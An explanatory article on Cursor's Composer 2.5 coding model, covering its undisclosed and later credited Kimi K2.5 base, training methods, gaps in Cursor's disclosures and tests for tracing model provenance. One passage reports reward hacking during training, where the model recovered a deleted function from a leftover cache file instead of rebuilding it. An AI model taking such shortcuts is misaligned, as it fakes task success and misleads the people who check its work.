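# Cursor's training disclosures for Composer 2.5

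## Cursor, its Composer models and the missing credit to Kimi

Composer 2.5 is an AI model for writing software. The American company Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its code editor, released the model in that editor on 18 May 2026. Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained and put online for others to download, and trained it further on programming. Cursor named Kimi in the launch announcement. It had not done so two months earlier when it launched the previous version, Composer 2, which was built on the same model, and a user found Kimi's name in the product's network traffic within a day. Commentators therefore read the Composer 2.5 announcement closely.

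Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing source code, with an added agent, a language model that can search a project, edit its files and run commands on request. The company offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) described how this made Cursor's prices and margins depend on its competitors. Its consumer subscriptions were also losing money, although it had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers by March 2026, according to Bloomberg.

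Cursor uses its Composer models to reduce that dependence. Composer 1 came out in October 2025, followed by Composer 1.5 and then, in March 2026, Composer 2. Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models process and generate). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost ten times as much for both input and output. SpaceX completed an all-stock purchase of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, on 14 August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

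The backers of Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, include Alibaba and Tencent. Fortune (2026) reported that the company raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion. Besides Cursor, its American users have included the delivery company DoorDash, which gives some of its simpler work to a later Kimi model, and the AI company Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model of its own.

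### From base model to product

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and code and adjusts the parameters so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on this step, and The Decoder judged that Cursor could not compete there. A company that can't compete on pretraining can take a model that someone else has trained and train it further. The base model is the one from which this further training starts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters for download, whether or not the data and code behind it are public. Cursor, like much of the industry, calls such models "open-source". A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training.

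Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes what Cursor then did to the model.

The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower mix of data dominated by code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects, and finished with a short round of training on worked examples of particular coding tasks. To check that the stage was useful, the team applied the recipe to a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, using three different amounts of compute, then gave all three versions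 the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Three checkpoints of one small model are weak evidence for a general law, but the result does explain why a company would include this stage.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by attempting tasks rather than by predicting existing text. It receives a task and a copy of a codebase in an isolated container, then reads and edits files, runs commands and responds to their output until it stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Each rollout gets a score, called the reward, for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Cursor also added smaller rewards and penalties for behaviour, such as a penalty for writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The tasks run in the same harness that customers use, which is the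 software that gives the model tools, instructions and files.

For each task, the training system produces a group of attempts, called rollouts, and compares their scores. Suppose two of four attempts fix the bug and score 1, while the other two fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so the successful attempts are 0.5 above it and the failed ones 0.5 below. The system then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Some developers also divide these differences by the spread of scores within the group. Cursor left that step out because when every attempt in a group is equally correct, the spread is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference in style into a large change to the parameters.

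To make replies faster for customers, Cursor trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check these predictions together instead of producing each token in turn. Cursor also sells Composer 2 at two speeds, and the faster variant, which is the default, costs three times as much as the standard one.

Customers can't see any of this. A developer types a request and receives code, while the model's parameters stay on a server. Customers learn about a model's provenance, meaning the earlier models and data that went into it, only if the vendor discloses it or the information leaks.

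### Composer 1 and a question left open

Cursor released Composer 1 on 29 October 2025. The company's announcement, *Composer*, described a mixture-of-experts model specialised for software engineering through reinforcement learning. It discussed the training infrastructure at some length, including thousands of graphics processors and hundreds of thousands of coding environments running at once, but did not say where the base model came from.

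On the same day, the software developer Simon Willison asked on his weblog whether Cursor had trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight one, such as the Chinese models Qwen or GLM. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, also recorded an exchange from October 2025 between users of the forum Hacker News and Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor. Asked whether Composer was a fine-tune of an existing open base model, Rush replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training," which did not answer the question. Rush did rule out one base model, however, dismissing as "Straight up untrue" a rumour that Cheetah, the prototype from which Composer grew, was built on a Grok model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

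Before Composer 2 existed, KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* treated it as established that Cursor and its rival Windsurf both relied on Chinese models, and explained the choice by price and performance. The public argument of March 2026 therefore repeated an earlier one, which affects how believable it is to call the missing credit to Kimi an "oversight".

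### Composer 2 and the identifier

Composer 2 came out on 19 March 2026. It scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's own coding test, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 38.0 for Composer 1. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said had provided a stronger base for reinforcement learning. A specialist could infer from that phrase that Cursor had started with an already pretrained model, but Cursor did not say in the post who had pretrained it or whether the starting model had changed since Composer 1.5. If it had changed, part of the improvement might have come from the new base. A later version of the post, which mentions the technical report, still does not name the base. The shorter changelog notice, Cursor's *Composer 2*, gave only performance and prices.

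Aman Sanger, a co-founder, told Bloomberg at the time that the model had learned exclusively from code and would not help anyone with taxes or poems. It later came out that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model that also handles images and video, so Sanger can only have been describing Cursor's share of the training. Even for that share, the technical report describes a mix "dominated" by code, not exclusively code.

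The discovery took less than a day. A developer who posts on X as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a small program that sits between an application and the internet and shows the data passing between them. VentureBeat reported the full model identifier that Fynn found: accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Its parts are as follows.

| Part | Likely meaning |
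|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere/models | Anysphere's account on the service that hosts the model |
| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" standing in for the decimal point |
| rl | further training by reinforcement learning |
| 0317 | 17 March, two days before the launch |
| s515 | unclear, perhaps step 515 of a training run |
| fast | the faster of the two variants on sale |

Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" and advised Cursor to at least rename the model ID. The post drew 2.6 million views. Fynn was right about Kimi K2.5 and the RL, but "just" was wrong because Cursor had also done continued pretraining, which the model ID doesn't mention.

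Fynn noted that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception and that the block was probably left out of Composer 2 by oversight. Cursor blocked it again soon afterwards. Had the block been in place on launch day, outsiders would have had to identify the base model another way or wait for Cursor to name it.

On its own, the identifier could have been a label left over from an earlier experiment. But according to Heloir Yan (2026), in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, also examined Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. He concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a further fine-tune of Moonshot's model. The matching tokenizer was not proof either, because a developer can use another model's tokenizer without using the model itself, but together with the identifier it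 made other explanations unlikely.

Fynn probably found the connection before Moonshot's staff did, as VentureBeat and Heloir Yan's article describe. The Decoder reported instead that it emerged only because Kimi employees had looked into the model themselves. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user linked to Fynn's post as the source and asked Cursor to confirm or deny the connection. The user also asked why the product did not display Kimi's name, which the Kimi licence requires large commercial users to do.

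### What Cursor and Moonshot said

Moonshot's first reactions were hostile, if the surviving accounts are right. Heloir Yan writes that Du publicly asked another Cursor co-founder, Michael Truell, why the company was neither respecting the licence nor paying fees, and that two of Du's colleagues backed up the connection to Kimi and then deleted their posts. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, a personal blog post from the same days, reports that several Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor had not asked them for a licence, and that the posts then disappeared. Both accounts are second-hand, describe posts that are no longer available, and differ in some details, but they agree that people inside Moonshot questioned Cursor's right to use the model and later withdrew what they had written.

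Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the use of Kimi in stages. According to Heloir Yan's reconstruction, he first wrote that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base", without naming it, and added that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the finished model had gone into that base. When pressed further, he named Kimi K2.5 and remarked that people really wanted him to say it. He also said that Cursor was complying with the licence through the terms of its inference partner, the company that runs the model for it.

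Sanger was more direct, calling it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promising, "We'll fix that for the next model." *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, presented these statements as the answer to questions users had been asking since the launch.

On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation". The post, which Willison (2026) reproduced in full, ended with a note saying that Cursor used the model through the training and serving platform of Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership."

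According to the personal blog, the deleted posts came from staff who did not know that Cursor had a licence through Fireworks. In its account, they saw no direct agreement and protested, and Cursor then explained the arrangement to them privately. Heloir Yan also thinks that Moonshot's commercial side had failed to brief its technical leaders. A less charitable theory was that Cursor had paid for a licence only after the story spread. Moonshot's note does not rule this out, because it gives no date or terms.

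Some evidence supports the innocent version. In a Sequoia Capital podcast, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks describe building Composer together, with Fireworks supplying the distributed computing for reinforcement learning on top of an open base. Such work takes time, so the two companies were evidently cooperating well before the launch. Only the contracts would show whether Fireworks already had Moonshot's authorisation to pass on.

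Cursor never gave a reason for the silence beyond calling it a miss. The Decoder thought that naming Kimi would have meant conceding that Cursor, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, could not build its own frontier model. VentureBeat pointed to Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation, which rested on its being a research company, and to the awkwardness of using a Chinese base model while American customers and officials were asking about supply chains. Nobody at Cursor has endorsed these inferences about its motives. But forgetfulness is not a very convincing explanation either, because Cursor had chosen not to answer the same question five months earlier, and whoever drafted the Composer 2 announcement must have known that readers wanted an answer.

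The Decoder also thought the secrecy was unnecessary, since starting from a strong open-weight model is common practice. It argued that Cursor could have advertised that a small team had taken a free model and come close to systems that cost billions. Heloir Yan makes the same case and points out that Kimi K2.5 was missing from every comparison chart Cursor published around the launch. Readers could therefore see how much Composer 2 had improved on Composer 1.5, but not how much it had improved on the model it was made from.

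### The technical report and Composer 2.5

Cursor published its technical report within days. Sasha Rush, the researcher who had sidestepped the question in October, wrote the announcement, *A technical report on Composer 2*. Its second sentence refers to "an open base model, Kimi K2.5", and it closes by thanking the Kimi team and Fireworks.

Cursor also explained its choice in the report. It had compared candidate base models on how well they predicted its internal code, their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of changing states, and how efficiently they would run. Kimi K2.5 came out ahead. Cursor could have included this ordinary engineering reasoning in the launch post in two sentences.

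By then the choice of base model was also becoming a political issue. On 29 April the chairmen of two US House committees opened an investigation into Anysphere and Airbnb over their use of Chinese models. The letter to Anysphere focused on Composer 2, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May and kept Sanger's promise. One sentence in its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, identifies the starting point as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same checkpoint used for Composer 2. Cursor's forum notice, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, lists the Kimi base last of five items under what was new, after the pricing and a week of doubled usage, and adds that Cursor did its own continued pretraining. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* mentions the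 Kimi base in its opening lines, as one specification among others.

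## What Cursor published about Composer 2.5 and what critics asked for

Cursor named Kimi as the base model for Composer 2.5, which answered the question that had embarrassed it in March. Outsiders also wanted to know what Cursor had trained the model on, how much computing power it had used and how it had tested the result. Cursor spread its answers across a launch post, a forum notice, a product page, an entry in its model documentation and an entry in its changelog. Kimi appears in the first three, but the documentation and changelog entries don't mention that the model had an outside base.

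### The five documents

Most of the information is in the launch post, where Cursor attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, harder reinforcement learning environments and new learning methods. More than half of the post is about how Cursor trained the model. Cursor describes giving the model written hints at the points where it had gone wrong, making synthetic tasks (training tasks that a program or a model creates, rather than a user) and spreading continued pretraining across many processors. It also volunteered two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In one, which nobody outside the company could have discovered on their own, the model recovered the outline of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

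Cursor disclosed much less about what went into the model. It wrote that it had used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, but did not give either number. It did not say where it got the code for continued pretraining, whether that code included customers' work, on what terms it was using Kimi, or whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

Cursor's forum notice summarized the same information more briefly. It added only that the synthetic tasks concentrated on long coding problems that take hundreds of tool calls (a tool call is a single search, edit or command). The "deep technical story" was in the launch post.

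On the product page, Cursor repeats that the model starts from Kimi K2.5 and states that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gave the other values in the accompanying chart as 7.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 7.5% for Kimi K2, the earlier Moonshot model behind it. Cursor has not published the total, so these percentages don't show how much compute the company used. The same was true of the share Lee Robinson gave for Composer 2 in March.

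According to AI Insight Log, Elon Musk shared the announcement on X and wrote that the model was "partially trained on Colossus 2", a data centre of his company SpaceXAI. Cursor does not say this in any of its five documents. It mentions Colossus 2 only as the place where Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a larger successor from scratch.

The product page also links to a post about what Cursor calls real-time RL. In this process, Cursor deploys a version of Composer, treats customers' interactions with it as reward signals, and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day. The summary refers to "Composer" without a version number, so customers can't tell from it whether their own sessions helped train Composer 2.5, or whether the model they use today is still the one Cursor tested in May.

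The documentation entry, Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, lists Cursor as the provider and introduces the model as "Cursor's own agentic model", which builds on Composer 2. The description is defensible, since Cursor trained the model further and sells it. But the entry doesn't mention Kimi, which would have taken only one more line, and a company's security reviewer would naturally check the documentation before approving a model. The changelog entry, also titled *Composer 2.5*, has prices, a few general claims about quality and a link to the announcement.

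### No technical report for Composer 2.5

Unlike Composer 2, Composer 2.5 does not appear to have a technical report. In December 2026, seven months after the release, Cursor's product page still listed only the Composer 2 report, next to the Composer 2.5 launch post. Researchers cited the post instead. For example, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (October 2026), a paper on the same family of training methods, cites it as *Cursor Team, Introducing Composer 2.5*.

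The nearest substitute, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. The five researchers, from Cursor and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to use written feedback to correct particular habits of a coding model without making it worse at coding. They write in a footnote that Cursor used "a version of the techniques described here" for Composer 2.5, but all their experiments use a far smaller Qwen model. The paper is good evidence that the method can work, but it contains no measurements of Composer 2.5 and does not cover that model's data, compute or safety.

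It is unclear how much of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* still applies to Composer 2.5. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Cursor had followed the Composer 2 recipe, with some updates. This is probably right about the main stages, because the launch post also describes continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, but readers can't assume that the details are the same. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that continued pretraining used AdamW as its optimizer, the algorithm that determines how to adjust the parameters after each batch of training data. For Composer 2.5, Cursor describes using Muon. The change suggests that Cursor did at least some new continued pretraining, but the company has not said whether it repeated the whole stage from Moonshot's original parameters or kept some of its earlier work.

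In its technical report on Composer 2, Cursor published scores for the three base models it had considered, which lets readers question its choice of Kimi K2.5. Kimi answered 83.2% of questions correctly on a test of coding knowledge, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's model did better than Kimi on the other two tests, which measured how well the models tracked changes and predicted Cursor's own code, though Kimi's efficiency also counted in its favour. Cursor published no such comparison for Composer 2.5 and did not explain why it kept the same base, although Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four weeks before the launch.

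The *Composer 2 Technical Report* finally compared Composer 2 with its base model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench to Composer 2's 61.3. In the main results table for Composer 2.5, Cursor compares the model with Composer 2, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but again leaves out Kimi K2.5. Readers can work out part of the missing comparison from the two sets of figures, but only for tests that did not change between the two publications.

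### What the critics asked for

The most complete list of complaints came out on launch day, in the newsletter Handy AI. Its review, *Model Drop* (2026), objected that Cursor had used its own benchmark, had credited Moonshot only after public pressure over Composer 2, had released no system card (a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), and had made the model available only inside Cursor. The reviewer, who described himself as a longtime fan of Cursor, still judged the model "more than credible" for its price.

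The objection to the benchmark is only partly fair. Cursor published results on three tests, two of which are public, and one of the public results is unflattering. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. Cursor builds the third test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions and keeps it largely private. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains why. Public tests leak into training data, so a model may remember the answers, and they describe tasks in far more detail than working programmers do. The median task description is 390 characters long in CursorBench and ranges from 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests Cursor examined.

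These are good reasons for having a private test, but they don't help an outsider find out whether Cursor tuned the model to it. Cursor has published only a couple of sample tasks. It also changed the test between the two releases. Composer 2 scored 61.3 in March, but it scores 52.2 on the newer version, which Cursor labels "harder tasks". Composer 2.5 scores 63.2 on that version, which is a gain of 11 points but looks like almost no progress next to the March figure. Cursor was right to rerun the older model, but it has not published how it made the tasks harder.

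Some users did not believe the numbers. *Model Drop* quotes a commenter on Hacker News who wrote that Cursor invited criticism by using "whatever these evals are" and that the model "wasn't even close in practice." That is one person's experience, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis got a more favorable result. It ran Composer 2.5 in Cursor's command-line tool and gave it 63 points on its index of coding agents. As *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported, that put it third, behind Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, each at a high reasoning setting and in its own maker's tool. Outsiders can therefore test the product without Cursor's help, but because the model runs only inside Cursor, they can't run it in another harness to find out how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

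Handy AI's reviewer also wondered whether the engineering Cursor described made any difference that users would notice. An ablation, in which the developer leaves out one ingredient at a time and measures the change in performance, would help answer this. Cursor published none for Composer 2.5, so readers can't tell which of the techniques described in its launch post worked.

In its summary of specifications, The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists only the data used for additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed. It also notes that Cursor did not identify the model that generated the synthetic tasks. In the launch post, Cursor explains that "the agent" deletes a feature from a working codebase so that the model in training can rebuild it, but not which model serves as the agent. If it was an earlier Composer, Cursor was largely building on its own work, whereas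 a competitor's model would mean that Composer 2.5 was developed partly with the model of a company nobody has named. On the product page, Cursor mentions using earlier Composer versions to set up training environments automatically, but that doesn't establish that they also generated the tasks.

Cursor has not explained why it keeps its data private, but the reason is probably commercial. Any competitor can download Kimi K2.5, but it would lack Cursor's data, tasks and experience of what programmers ask for. A detailed inventory would make these easier to copy. This reason does not apply to the system card, because a company can report, for example, that it tested whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in a file without revealing how it trained the model.

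The website Awesome Agents also called for scrutiny of the release. *Model Drop* argued that Cursor's more open credit to Moonshot did nothing for federal contractors and other regulated customers who could not accept a model with a Beijing-trained base at all. Cursor has since moved some way towards meeting their needs. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

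Cursor can fairly say that it kept Aman Sanger's promise to name the base model. AI Insight Log agreed, and thought the engineering details were more typical of a model company than an application company. But Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* describes a broader promise, to address provenance more clearly in future announcements. Provenance includes data as well as earlier models, and Cursor was hardly clearer about data in May than in March.

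### How other developers compare

Other AI companies also leave out much of what Cursor left out. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as the amount of hardware used in training, with a written standard for adequate disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM came first with 95. Midjourney and xAI, the original maker of the Grok models that Cursor now works on with SpaceX, tied for last with 14.

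Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored neither Cursor nor Moonshot, so any comparison is informal. Cursor would probably do better than Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, because those six companies earned no points in that category. Readers of the Composer 2.5 launch post can work out that it is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, and they can download the model it was built on.

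Cursor would do badly on training data, as many other companies did. Twelve of the indicators cover how a developer acquired its data. For each type of data, including licensed material, synthetic data and records of customers' use, Wan and colleagues ask for the five main sources. They found that data and computing power were among the subjects companies were most secretive about. A figure such as "25 times as many synthetic tasks" would probably not satisfy them, because Cursor has never published the number it is relative to.

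Cursor's 85% has the same weakness. The Israeli company AI21 Labs gave more useful figures in 2024, when it disclosed that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs) and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Outsiders can use such numbers to estimate costs and compare models. By 2025 AI21 Labs had stopped publishing them, though it was still among the three most transparent companies in the index.

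The missing system card is harder to defend as common industry practice than Cursor's limited disclosure about its data. Cursor released a widely used model without any account of its risks, whereas Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. They did criticize the quality of those evaluations, citing problems such as vague methods, results that outsiders could not reproduce and too little third-party testing.

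The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may be relevant. Stanford CRFM found that such developers earned on average around five times as many points as others on the resources that go into a model, such as data and compute. One plausible explanation is that corporate buyers demand documentation before they sign. Cursor sells to businesses too, so it could come under the same pressure. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher, so a small firm could improve its score quickly without giving away its most valuable data.

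Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds uneven progress in what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects, and warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have developers share information privately. Cursor's dealings with Congress fit this pattern. The public learned of its possible move away from Chinese models from the committees' report, not from Cursor's own pages on Composer.

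Among coding tools, the closest comparison is Windsurf, a Cursor rival that KrASIA also reported was relying on a Chinese model. For a time, customers of both companies had to learn about the base models from outsiders. Multiple companies start from open-weight models and compete on further training, infrastructure and user experience, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*.

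### What Cursor stated, item by item

The table sorts the disclosures by the model they apply to. The middle column includes statements by Moonshot about Composer 2, chiefly the licensing note that Willison reproduced. Some of what is in that column may not hold for Composer 2.5.

| | Stated for Composer 2.5 | Stated only for Composer 2 | Not stated for Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Kimi K2.5 | Rival candidates and their scores | Why Cursor kept it |
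| Starting checkpoint | Same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 | Nothing further | Whether any of Composer 2's training was reused |
| Compute | 85% from Cursor's own training | Nvidia B300 chips for continued pretraining | Total in FLOP |
| Method | Written feedback, synthetic tasks, Muon | Length of stages, reward design | Gain from each technique |
| Data | 25 times as many synthetic tasks | Mix dominated by code, types of RL task | Sources, amounts, task-writing model |
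| User data | Only a general post on real-time RL | Tasks modelled on common uses | Whether customers' sessions were used |
| Licence | Nothing | Authorised partnership through Fireworks | Terms, and whether they cover 2.5 |
| Safety tests | Nothing | Tests of working behaviour, not of risks | Any risk evaluation or system card |

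## Checking the base model and the licence

Cursor's statement that Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5 is probably true. The company had a commercial reason to keep a Chinese base out of its announcement, as it did in March, and no reason to invent one. But outsiders can't download Composer 2.5, so they have few ways to confirm the statement. The statement also doesn't specify which saved copy of the parameters Cursor started from, or on what terms it uses Moonshot's work.

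### Kimi K2.5 and why Cursor chose it

Moonshot trained K2.5 in stages, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It first trained a text model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens. It then added a component for reading images and video and trained the combined model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material. The last stage was post-training, which uses example answers and reinforcement learning to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and uses tools.

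K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 3% of its parameters for any one token. Most of the parameters sit in sub-networks called experts. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explained that at each layer a small gating component scores 384 experts for the current token, and the model runs only the eight with the highest scores. That is about 2% of the experts, but the overall share of parameters used is higher because every token also passes through parts that Moonshot did not divide into experts, such as the attention layers, which relate a token to the ones before it.

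This design lets a model store a lot while doing little arithmetic for each token. The server still has to hold every expert in memory, about a terabyte in this case, because any of them may be needed next. K2.5 uses an unusually small share of its parameters for each token, even for a model of this type. The agency Digital Applied (2026) compared K2's active share with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 9.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 27.7% for Mixtral 8x22B.

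The sparsity complicated Cursor's training. Computers round the numbers they add, so two programs running the same model can score the experts slightly differently, and a tiny difference may be enough to swap one expert for another. During reinforcement learning, one program produced the model's attempts and another adjusted its parameters, so the second could end up correcting an expert that the attempt hadn't used. Cursor and Fireworks largely solved this by having the first program record which experts it had used and making the second use the same ones, unless the second program's own scores made them implausible.

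An appendix to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains the three tests that Cursor used, along with efficiency, to choose Kimi. Kimi scored highest on the knowledge test, whose questions Cursor wrote from cases where an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web. The test therefore favours a base model that can recall facts that earlier Composer models had to look up.

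In Cursor's state-tracking test, a model sees a file and a long series of edits and has to write out the final version. On average, DeepSeek V3.2's answers were off by 66 characters, Kimi K2.5's by 86 and GLM-5's by 92. The test is a poor guide to overall coding ability, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was off by 103 but scored 63.9 on CursorBench, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5.

The third test conflicts most with Cursor's account of why it chose Kimi. It measures how well each model predicts Cursor's private code by adding up −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A lower total means better prediction. (Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is the exponential of the average per token.) DeepSeek's total was 11.75 million, Kimi's 13.81 million and GLM-5's 14.11 million, so DeepSeek's was about 15% lower than Kimi's. Yet Cursor co-founder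 Sanger had written on X that Kimi "proved to be the strongest" of many base models on "perplexity-based evals". His statement is wrong for this test, though Cursor may have run others of this kind that it has not published.

That leaves programming knowledge and efficiency as the likely reasons, and Cursor published no measurements of efficiency. It ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those drastically. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't use public leaderboards to check whether Cursor chose well.

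### How an outsider can test a claimed base

For Composer 2, the evidence was the leaked identifier and the tokenizer. According to the technology site KOCPC, Moonshot's Yulun Du called the tokenizer "completely consistent" with Kimi's. Developers seldom replace a tokenizer during further training, because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token. A different tokenizer would therefore have been strong evidence against a Kimi base, but the match probably could not even show whether that base was K2.5 or its predecessor, K2.

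Researchers have also developed statistical tests that compare what two models write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent. They give both models the same *T* short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and calculate the share of prompts on which the first token of the reply is the same:

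μ = (number of matching first tokens) / *T*

A high μ means little by itself, because unrelated models often agree too. The researchers also compare the suspect with control models that are not its parent. For example, the suspect might match Kimi on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control model on 400. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the test counts the suspect as derived from Kimi. On more than 600 public models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were parent and child, and the test found 80 to 90% of all such pairs.

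Those models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, and many had received only light further training. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy training on large, varied data can erase the resemblance. Cursor's training was heavy, and Federico Cassano, its research lead for Composer 2, said on the Sequoia podcast that the continued pretraining was "almost sort of pre-training scale". If this test failed to connect Composer with Kimi, that would be only weak evidence against a connection.

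How customers access a model also affects how well these tests work. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) reran the method of Nikolić and colleagues with many of the suspect models receiving prompts wrapped in a chat format. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the method identified 19% of related pairs. It did far better when both models received bare prompts, and ranked pairs slightly more accurately than the new method Zhang and colleagues proposed.

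Zhang and colleagues' method, also called Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording don't matter. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy came from which. The method similarly relies on wrong answers that a model shares with its parent. Correct answers don't help, because any competent model may give them.

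The method starts with 3,000 questions, and the source model answers each one several times with the options in a different order. A question is kept only if the source model picks the same wrong option in almost every order and by a clear margin, and an unrelated model seldom picks that option. The best 40 questions become the source model's fingerprint. The tester then puts them to the suspect model, again in every order, and counts how often it gives the same answers. In one example, the source was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10.

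Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 93.5% in a separate trial where some suspects ran with different system prompts, retrieved documents or sampling settings. These are strong results for a test that uses only text. But at that false-alarm rate, comparing one suspect with a hundred unrelated bases would still produce about one false match on average. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should use the score as the sole basis for attribution.

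Using Stemma on Composer has other problems. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and K2.5 has about 74 times as many. The study counted distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs, as relatives, so a match would not prove that Cursor started from Kimi's parameters. It also counted any two members of a model family as related, so its accuracy figure does not measure how well Stemma identifies the exact parent.

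Moonshot may have a stronger test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that models tend to retain material from late in training better than material from early on. If a model assigns systematically higher probability to a developer's later training examples than to the earlier ones, it very likely descends from that developer's training run, since an independent model's probabilities would have no reason to follow that order. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all but six showed a correlation so strong that it would arise by chance at most about once in a hundred million times. The test requires knowing the order of the training data, which outsiders don't know for Kimi.

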